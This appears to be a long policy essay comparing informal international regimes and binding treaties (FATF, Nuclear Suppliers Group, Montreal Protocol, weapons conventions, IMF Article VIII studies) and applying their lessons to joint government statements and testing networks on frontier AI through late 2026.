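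Supporters could argue that inspectors got into reactors they had never been able to visit. Critics replied that the group had rewarded India, whose test had led to the group's creation. China then went ahead with two more reactors for Pakistan, which had no exemption, and argued that a contract from before China joined the group in 2004 already covered them. Many other governments doubted this but had no legal means of stopping the sale, and the exemption for India made it harder to object on principle.

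### What the four regimes have in common

These regimes shared four advantages. A fairly small number of countries controlled most of the activity, at least at the start. The officials who made the promises could apply them at home through existing law or get the law changed. Members could see at least part of what the others were doing. Finally, the members controlled something that outsiders needed.

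| Regime | Domestic power | What others can check | What outsiders need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Bank supervision | Published rules and capital ratios | Access to large financial centres |
| FATF | Fines for banks | Laws, and to some extent practice | Foreign banks and payments |
| Securities memorandum | Power to demand records | Answers to requests | Foreign investors and good standing |
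| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Export licences | Reactors and known sales | Fuel and equipment |

Enforcement has been weaker where compliance is hard to check. FATF can check a country's laws more easily than the daily work of thousands of banks, and countries have complied more fully with the requirements on laws. The largest economies have also faced the least pressure. The EU kept a failing grade, the United States delayed Basel III and pressed for India's exemption, and China held back audit papers for years. When a large country did give way, as China did in 2022, it was under threat from another large country acting under its own law.

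Silvers warned that as more countries cooperate, a haven that stays out can attract more of the business that wants to avoid supervision. The suppliers in Malaysia played a similar role in nuclear trade. A regime may therefore need to put the most pressure on the last few countries that haven't joined.

These four regimes are well known partly because they lasted. A proper test of the conditions would also include informal regimes that met them and still collapsed. The conditions are best read as having helped these regimes, and their absence as a reason to doubt that a similar regime would work.

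### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

AI meets the condition about numbers well. A handful of companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so the two governments could settle a great deal between them. Their rivalry wouldn't necessarily prevent cooperation, since the United States and the Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group during the Cold War. But neither was the main target of that group's rules, whereas any limit on frontier AI would apply first to the United States and China, and informal regimes have had the most trouble restraining large members.

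Governments differ in their powers over domestic AI developers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from developers and fine them, and Chinese authorities have broad control over companies based in China. The United States has strong powers over exports but no general federal system for licensing frontier models. An American official who promised other governments that a domestic developer would delay a model might be unable to keep the promise without new legislation or the company's consent.

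Regulators and researchers can test a model once a company has released it, but they can't easily see one that is still in training or used only inside the company. A peer review could check whether a country has passed an AI law, but FATF's experience suggests that governments might then pass the law and enforce it weakly. Useful reviews would have to include tests of models or visits to developers, much as researchers tested banks by posing as suspicious customers.

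Computer chips are the closest equivalent to uranium and reactors. Training frontier AI models requires very large numbers of advanced chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. These controls are meant mainly to slow a rival's military and technological progress. China can't regain the freedom to buy by meeting safety conditions, whereas India could get fuel by accepting inspections. Chip controls also can't stop people from copying an existing model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

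A public blacklist of countries with weak AI rules would need businesses to help enforce it, as banks do for FATF. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are the obvious candidates. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some large AI training runs. Under such a law, a blacklist could lead cloud companies to check some customers more closely, but without one they would have little reason to turn away paying customers. The list would also put very little pressure on the countries where the largest cloud companies are based.

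Information exchange looks like the easiest method to copy. AI agencies could agree to share test results and incident reports, and to help one another get records from developers. But an agency can only share what it can obtain, a problem IOSCO solved by screening its applicants. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models with the companies' cooperation and has no legal power to demand access. To join under admission rules like IOSCO's, Britain would have to give the institute that power or send a different regulator.

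## Whether binding treaties change what states do

States comply with most of the treaties they join, and advocates of binding rules on AI can cite that record against informal regimes. But a government may comply easily because it promised only what it already planned to do. To tell whether the treaty made a difference, a researcher would have to know what that government would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

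### Easy promises

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about a school board to explain why high compliance with treaties may not show that they change what states do. A board member who favours budget cuts goes to concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse much less, and in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She counts equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

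They suggested that a better measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Some treaties that look demanding are shallow for particular members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change measured emissions cuts against 1990 levels, and *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* points out that Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply when the Soviet economy collapsed. Russia could therefore comply with little further effort. The superpowers' respect for the unratified SALT II limits is also less impressive than it looks because, according to Downs and colleagues, the limits left room for 50% to 70% more nuclear weapons.

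Downs and colleagues used a version of the repeated game to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a deal, and each punishes cheating by raising tariffs again. Sustaining a 5% tariff cut required the threat of only two rounds of punishment, but even a threat to retaliate forever could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs, but the pattern suggests that researchers saw so much compliance and so little enforcement because governments were mostly sticking to shallow deals.

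Downs and colleagues found some evidence in trade. Under the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. Governments then negotiated much deeper commitments together with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The researchers thought that governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement.

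### Failing without meaning to

The argument was aimed at scholars who thought enforcement mattered little. The best-known statement of their view is *On Compliance*, by two American lawyers, Chayes and Chayes (1993). They assumed that states generally try to comply. Reconsidering whether each commitment is worthwhile takes officials' time, so ministries tend to follow a rule once it exists, and an official who proposes to break it openly has to persuade the others. Negotiation also builds support within a government. For instance, about ten departments and agencies, including NASA, had to clear the American position on the 1985 ozone convention.

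On this view, when states fall short of their treaty obligations, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, or economic and social changes the government can't control. Sanctions don't fix any of these problems, and they mostly hurt weak countries. It makes more sense to settle what the text means, provide help and make every state's conduct more visible.

Chayes and Chayes doubted that anyone, including themselves, could prove that states tend to comply with their obligations, because nobody knows how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also warned that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

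Downs and colleagues replied by citing cases of deliberate cheating. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% larger than they had announced. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, so clearer wording or financial help would not have stopped it. The United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

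The two views partly describe different agreements. An AI agency with four employees that doesn't file the incident reports its government promised probably needs more employees, but that kind of help wouldn't address a government's decision to hide a training run.

### A test on currency restrictions

Political scientists have tested whether binding treaties change what states do by studying Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that are short of foreign currency sometimes restrict payments for imports and other current transactions, and a country that accepts Article VIII promises not to. Members choose when to accept it and can't formally withdraw afterwards. The IMF doesn't directly reward them for accepting or punish them for staying out, so researchers have a fair chance of isolating the effect of the legal commitment.

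In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons published a study of Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's Articles of Agreement, which bars members from restricting payments for current transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. After allowing for economic conditions, she found that countries that had accepted this obligation were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She thought governments were protecting their reputation with investors.

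von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, took Simmons's data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that much of the change came too early. About four years before countries signed, the share of them with restrictions fell sharply, from 70% to 31%. After similar adjustments for economic conditions, countries in those last four years behaved no differently from existing signatories. The IMF's own practice helps to explain this, because its staff usually encouraged a country to sign once it had removed its restrictions.

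Adjusting for economic conditions doesn't solve the problem if something that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets, affects both decisions. Von Stein therefore modelled the two decisions together. In simplified form:

Tendency to sign = wγ + μ

Tendency to restrict = α + xβ + ε

Here w and x are conditions that researchers can measure, such as economic growth, and γ and β are their effects. The term α is a country's baseline tendency to restrict, which can differ between signatories and other countries. The terms μ and ε stand for everything unmeasured. If unmeasured factors make a government both more eager to sign and less inclined to restrict, μ and ε are negatively correlated, and in an ordinary comparison the effect of those factors looks like an effect of the treaty.

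Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 among signatories. After accounting for this, she found that signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict again in the first year after it lifted its restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Qualifying takes enough effort to deter governments that aren't serious, so a signature gives investors information even if it doesn't constrain the government that signed.

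Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. A government may remove its restrictions early because it wants to sign, so the treaty is partly responsible for the early change. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes such estimates unreliable. Hidden factors explained only a small part of the gap between the two results. When Simmons and Hopkins removed the correction for these factors but kept the rest of von Stein's model, the estimated first-year effect rose only from about 10 to 14 points. Most of the gap came from how each model treated the time since a country's last restriction.

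They then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and found an effect close to the original one. But this method assumes that researchers have measured everything important, which von Stein doubted.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) later reanalysed the data in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, allowing for hidden factors but making fewer assumptions about how they behave. They estimated an average effect on signatories of 5.9 percentage points, and the effect stayed between about 5 and 10 points for ten years. Joining would have required a larger change from non-signatories, 10.5 points, which they took as evidence of screening. Their estimate of how the hidden factors were related was very imprecise, so these figures are less exact than they look.

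A legal commitment with no penalty behind it probably had a real but modest effect. The evidence comes from one article of one treaty, and the comparison was with not signing. Nobody tested whether a finance minister's public, non-binding promise would have worked as well.

A treaty should matter most when a later government wouldn't have signed it. Research that Warren co-wrote found that the effect of signing Article VIII depended on how the executive's political orientation shifted, which supports the idea that changes of government matter. A new government can presumably drop a non-binding text more easily, but the studies of Article VIII can't confirm that.

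### What 224 studies found

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and their co-authors tried to answer this question for treaties in general in a 2022 synthesis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They concluded, in the words of its title, that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects". According to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier, the team went through some 24,000 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

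The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so the team put the results on one scale by converting each to a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. But a z-statistic also rises with the amount of data, so a high one may reflect a small effect measured precisely.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarised the results for policymakers. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects, but the team found no measurable effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea or security. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards and no better health. GATT, a trade agreement that does not cover children's rights, was associated with less child labour. ABC 17 News reported that the Fourth Geneva Convention,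 which protects civilians in war, was also linked to worse outcomes.

The team compared four features of treaty design: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Among treaties outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier defined enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. The team had listed the comparison in advance in a published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. That plan also counted "naming and shaming", a much softer form of pressure, as enforcement.

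The transparency result counts against Chayes and Chayes, who relied heavily on transparency. The enforcement result supports Downs and colleagues. Trade treaties worked with or without an enforcement clause, but reciprocity probably explains this apparent exception. As *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out, trade partners exchange concessions, while a government gains nothing comparable when another treats its own citizens well. A country that breaks a trade deal can lose access to its partner's market even if the treaty mentions no sanctions.

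"Mostly failed" is too strong a conclusion from this evidence. A study can find no effect because the treaty did nothing or because there were too few data to detect one, and Poirier and Hoffman accepted that researchers had not studied some treaties well enough. The human rights results are especially doubtful. Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which leaves very few non-members for comparison. The political scientist Christopher Fariss has also argued that human rights monitors became stricter over the years, so a government could behave as before and get a worse rating.

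Pooling many studies doesn't remove the selection problem in each of them. Selection may explain some of the harmful effects, if repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, as Poirier and Hoffman suggested. It could also affect the result on enforcement, since states that accept a court's sanctions may be the ones that already planned to comply.

The timing of the effects can also be interpreted in two ways. Studies found larger effects around the time of signing than after ratification or entry into force. Poirier thought the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between officials, might matter more than the resulting law. If he is right, a well-publicised summit that ends in a non-binding declaration could have much of the same effect. But governments in von Stein's data had changed their behaviour before they signed, and some may have done so for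 reasons unrelated to the treaty.

The synthesis offers little support for soft law, because it did not compare treaties with non-binding agreements. Case studies can make that comparison, but the cases also differ in many ways besides their legal form.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty that worked. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* describes how governments negotiated and signed it within two years of the discovery that ozone over Antarctica had dropped sharply, even though the American industries affected were worth more than $350 billion in today's money.

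The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, but they ended up having to stop almost all production and use by 1996. The treaty became much stricter because of its design. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. Developing countries got later deadlines, and since 1991 a fund has paid their extra costs. Members can also tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, which binds the minority without a new round of ratification.

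Downs and colleagues doubted that this was deep cooperation. They cited 1994 research that concluded the protocol had written down cuts polluters were willing to make anyway, and noted that most of the cuts came before ratification. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* also accepts some uncertainty about how far the treaty sped up the reductions. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, which fits the selection argument.

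These doubts apply more to the original 1987 treaty than to its later versions. Developing countries' CFC use was rising when they joined, yet they agreed to phase CFCs out by 2010. Most of them probably would not have done this on the same schedule without the fund or the threat to their trade.

The protocol has also had both kinds of compliance problem. In 1995 Russia told the other members that it would miss the 1996 deadline because its economy had collapsed. International donors paid to close its CFC factories, members restricted its exports in the meantime, and production ended in 2000. This is close to what Chayes and Chayes recommended. In 2018, scientists using data from air-monitoring stations reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Inspectors had not found the illegal producers. Emissions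 fell again after China's government acted against them.

The treaty's success may be only partly due to its being binding. Governments could have set up a fund without a treaty and restricted trade through their own laws, as nuclear exporters do. The two-thirds vote is the feature that a non-binding text could hardly copy, because it commits even the governments that voted against a change.

### Biological and chemical weapons

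The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention required little more of it. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty, joined it, and then expanded its secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected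 in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would not detect cheating and might expose companies' secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons.

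The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is equally binding but has a permanent inspectorate. Members declare their stockpiles, and inspectors visit chemical plants and watch members destroy the weapons. By July 2023, when the United States finished, members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared.

Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for that. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, long before the treaty, and the Cold War had ended by the time the treaty took effect. Inspectors have also had more success with declared weapons than with hidden ones. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. No member has ever used its right to demand a surprise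 inspection of another.

Even so, a programme the size of Biopreparat would be hard to hide in an industry that inspectors visit regularly. Since both conventions are binding, the difference between them is better evidence for the value of checking compliance than for the value of making a treaty binding.

### Nuclear cuts without a treaty

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from most places where it had deployed them. It would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

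Neither side signed anything, consulted a parliament or agreed to inspections, yet both withdrew thousands of weapons within about a year. The START treaty on long-range weapons took nine years to negotiate. The presidents signed it two months before Bush's announcement, but it did not enter into force until December 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

The presidents had an unusually easy problem, because each side had good reasons to cut its nuclear weapons even if the other moved slowly. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, both governments worried that control of Soviet warheads might be lost, and the American army had little use left for nuclear artillery in Europe.

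The lack of verification mattered more once relations had soured. American officials accused Russia of keeping ground-force warheads that it had promised to eliminate. Russia said it had cut its tactical arsenal by three quarters. Without a treaty or inspections, outsiders have no agreed count to settle the dispute.

| Case | Binding? | How others can check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | National reports, air measurements | Near-total phase-out of CFCs |
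| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | No inspections | Vast secret Soviet programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | Inspections | Declared stocks destroyed, some hidden weapons used |
| Nuclear announcements of 1991 | No | Very little | Fast, large cuts, with Russia's record in dispute |

The Soviet Union broke a binding ban on one kind of weapon that took effect in 1975, and in 1991 it began to carry out large cuts in another kind that it had never legally promised to make. These two cases refute both the claim that states comply only with binding agreements and the claim that they always comply with them. They can't show which form works better on average, because the Soviet leadership wanted very different things in 1975 and 1991, and four famous cases are not a fair sample of agreements.

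### Declarations and conventions on the North Sea

Comparing treaties with non-binding agreements is more useful when the same governments used both on the same problem at once, as roughly happened in the North Sea. Treaties from the 1970s covered pollution there, but progress under them was slow. From 1984 the coastal states' environment ministers also held a series of conferences that produced non-binding declarations. In London in 1987 they promised to cut the nutrients and dangerous substances flowing into the sea by around half between 1985 and 1995. Nutrients, mainly nitrogen and phosphorus from farms and sewage, feed algae that can use up the oxygen in the water.

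Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared this case with air pollution and fishing subsidies. They confirmed that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily in non-binding forums. They gave more weight to flexibility than to the usual explanations, which are that ministers can avoid ratification at home or don't worry about the cost of promises they needn't keep. The North Sea conferences, for example, needed only the countries around that sea, whereas the treaty on pollution from land also included countries such as Spain and Portugal, which had less at stake.

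Much of what the ministers had promised then became binding law. The EU adopted directives on sewage and on nitrates from farming in 1991, and in 1992 governments replaced the old treaties with the OSPAR Convention, which covers the whole north-east Atlantic. *North Sea Pollution Control* (2012) concludes that the conferences, the convention and the EU served different functions, and that effective cooperation needed all three.

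This case comes closest to a fair test of whether legal form matters, but the declarations and the laws influenced each other, so nobody can say what either would have achieved alone. The results also varied with the source of the pollution. Most of the countries roughly met the 1995 target for phosphorus, which they could remove at sewage works and keep out of detergents, but most missed it for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms.

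Binding law did not quickly solve the nitrogen problem either. Germany was still breaking the nitrates directive in 2018, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it. Germany tightened its fertiliser rules again in 2020, after the European Commission threatened to seek daily fines.

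## What governments' joint statements on frontier AI commit them to

Governments' joint statements on frontier AI contain no target comparable to the North Sea ministers' promise to cut pollution by about half by 1995, which anyone could later check. The four main statements are the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the text that G7 leaders agreed at Evian in June 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026, and the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security of November 2026. None is a treaty, but they differ in how much the signatories promised to do themselves.

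### Affirm, encourage, call for, commit

Representatives of 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They "affirm" that frontier developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, "encourage" them to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, and "resolve" to work together and support scientific research. The signatories accept that national approaches may differ, so a government could sign the declaration without changing its domestic policy.

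Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes two passages from the G7 leaders at Evian. In the first, the leaders agreed to share data and to have "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. In the second, they asked the G7's cyber expert group, an existing body of financial authorities, to improve information sharing and identify good practice "as appropriate". Giving a named group a task is a small step beyond Bletchley, but "as appropriate" lets the group decide how much to do.

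The September text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes three requests and no specific promises. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds, which it doesn't define. It also asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The last two requests cover the signatories' own countries, but the leaders didn't say what any of those countries would do. Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, because a test that a company sets itself is not mandatory. Legislatures can require testing, and the leaders who signed have more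 influence over their legislatures than OpenAI does.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) uses the word "commit" repeatedly, but its verbs become weaker in the details. The signatories are "committed to establishing a common framework" for evaluating frontier models, which shared technical standards "would" support. They "agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could" include test results. On incidents, they "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They mention the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but set no deadline.

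Two promises in the Paris Declaration are easier to check. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. Finland, France and the Netherlands need to do little to keep the second promise, because a 2019 EU directive already requires channels for people who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extended the directive to breaches of the Act from August 2026. Bahrain or Sierra Leone may need to do more, but few people there work on frontier models.

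The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this commitment has no effect where no such standards exist.

| Text | Typical verbs | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | affirm, encourage, resolve | Low | Low | None |
| Evian, June 2026 | enhance, identify, encourage | Low | Low | Low |
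| Call for Control, September 2026 | call for, explore | Low | Low | None, but proposes an institution |
| Paris, November 2026 | commit, agree, recognize | Low | Low to moderate | None |

The scores for Evian rest on the passages that Bitter quotes. The Paris Declaration is the only one of the four that a cautious government lawyer might worry is binding. Heads of state and government signed it, it includes the words "we commit today", and it has no clause denying legal force. The judges in Qatar's case against Bahrain looked at such features. But nine companies also signed the declaration, which can't make them parties to a treaty, and it refers to "policy makers, researchers and developers" where a treaty would refer to parties. The Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement". A court would very probably read it as non-binding.

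The Paris statement cites earlier texts for support, much as the financial supervisors did in the summer. It lists the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments, Evian, the Call and a Security Council meeting. Everything on that list is non-binding, whereas Buch could point banks to DORA, which they already had to obey.

### Who signed and who stayed out

The Call stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so the number of signatories depends on the date. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president's office listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, with both Finland's president and prime minister signing. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another government may have joined in between, or someone may have counted Finland twice.

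Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the Call. Britain, France and Japan signed in Paris seven weeks later, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Only five countries are on both the September and Paris lists. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission supported the Call but did not sign in Paris.

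| | Bletchley | Evian | Call | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| China | Yes | No | No | No |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The companies partly make up for the American government's absence from Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, as did Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. No Chinese developer signed, nor did Google, Meta or xAI. While a company can promise to test its own models, it can't promise that its government will share an incident report or refrain from overruling it.

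China's signature at Bletchley means less than it appears to, because China did not join the smaller group of governments and companies that supported a more demanding plan on the summit's second day. Under that plan, governments would help test new models before release. The group included the United States, Britain, the EU and eight other countries. Downs and colleagues would have expected the more demanding plan to attract fewer participants.

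### What Bletchley started

The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, the oldest of these statements, looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they did, in Seoul. Summits followed in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The hosts renamed the summit as its focus changed, from "Safety" to "Action" and then "Impact". In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, although China signed it. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little about national security.

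The first summit also led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The team published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report gives governments a common account of the evidence, but they don't have to act on it.

National institutes for testing AI are probably the most useful result of that period. Britain and the United States both announced theirs during the week of the summit. The declaration did little to create them, because Britain had already given £100 million to a task force that became its institute. The summit may have affected the timing, since governments like to have something to announce when they meet.

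The later texts have had less time to produce results. The Security Council held a meeting on frontier AI two days after the Call appeared, but France, which had not signed the Call, had arranged the meeting. The Paris signatories did cite the Call as groundwork in their own text. Neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration provides any money. The fairest early test of the Paris text will be whether its nine governments open the repository and publish test results in the same format, since both steps cost little and outsiders can check them.

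### The network of testing institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes and offices launched a network in San Francisco that November with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They announced more than $11 million from governments and private foundations for research on AI-generated content. Part of the American share was to come through the aid agency USAID, which the next administration closed within a year.

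Members have run joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, several languages and whether it made things up when answering from a given text. A later exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Its organisers cared more about methods than scores. A model's score can change with the number of attempts it gets, the tools it has and the wording of the task, so two institutes that run nominally the same test may publish different results.

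Agreeing on shared test methods is a coordination problem, and the network's members have worked on it without a treaty, as game theory would predict. But their first testing exercise used a model that Meta had already released for anyone to download. The network has no right to test unreleased models, and the British and American institutes have tested them only under agreements with the developers.

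The network has also survived a change of American policy. The Trump administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so both names lost the word "safety". The network's ability to change its name and emphasis quickly, which would have been harder for a treaty body, helped keep the United States in. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the members also lost interest in some of the risks they set out to study.

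The Paris signatories recognised the role that the network "can play" in making evaluations more comparable. The United States belongs to the network, so it could take part in some of the technical work the declaration proposes without signing the declaration.

The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have issued joint guidance on AI, including an April 2024 guide to deploying AI systems securely and a May 2025 guide to protecting AI data. This guidance advises organisations that run AI systems but doesn't commit the agencies to do anything for one another. It does show that American agencies will coordinate closely with trusted partners on technical questions.

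### The American order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days before the Evian summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its frontier models, citing national security. According to Bitter, Anthropic complied and shut them down worldwide without advance notice. Users in allied countries lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in.

Bitter does not name the law behind the order. If the aim was to keep the models from foreigners, export control law is a plausible basis. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, as it did in August 2022 with Nvidia's best AI chips. But an export restriction would normally leave Americans free to use a product at home, so it doesn't by itself explain a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic may have been unable to separate permitted users from forbidden ones, or the government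 may have used another power. The legal basis matters to allies because they could be exempted from an export rule but not from an order to withdraw a model altogether.

The order did not break any promise in the Bletchley Declaration, the main joint statement on frontier AI that the United States had signed. The declaration doesn't mention access to models or require a government to warn others before it restricts a model. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether governments keep non-binding promises. It does show that the existing texts didn't cover access to models, which their signatories turned out to care about a great deal.

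The allies responded by asking for access and talking about independence. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for a session on the last day at Evian, as did executives from AI companies in the other member countries and India. President Macron said afterwards that he expected progress within weeks on wider access to leading American models. Bitter also mentions reports of a "trusted partner" programme, a coalition on AI that the United States would lead. No G7 government seems to have retaliated, which is understandable because the obvious way to do so would be to stop using the models.

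Bitter lists the EU's InvestAI, France's PROQCIMA, Britain's ProQure and Italy's signing of the Volta Declaration as evidence of the push for independence. These are weak evidence of a reaction to the order. The EU announced InvestAI in February 2025, and PROQCIMA is a quantum computing programme from 2024. Bitter's more careful claim, that the order accelerated a worry G7 members already had, is easier to accept.

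The passages that Bitter quotes from the Evian text don't promise notice or continued access. The Paris Declaration doesn't provide these either, since its early warning provisions are about AI incidents and the United States didn't sign it. A treaty might have helped a little by requiring a government to notify and consult its partners, who would have had a legal claim if it didn't. But a treaty on AI models would almost certainly still have let a government act for its own security, as trade agreements usually do.

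A trusted partner programme that gave other countries access to the best American models could matter more than any of these joint statements. Control over that access could give the US government the kind of influence that nuclear suppliers have over buyers, and it could ask partners for security measures or shared testing in return. It could also make demands unrelated to safety, and partners would have no agreed text to cite if they objected.

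### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have worked on a narrower arrangement between themselves. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks. Officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but that meeting led to no second round.

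After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of an "AI dialogue" would take place in November, while the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Chinese statement as a single page with few details. The arrangement is a very imprecise commitment because it rests on two separate announcements with no common text.

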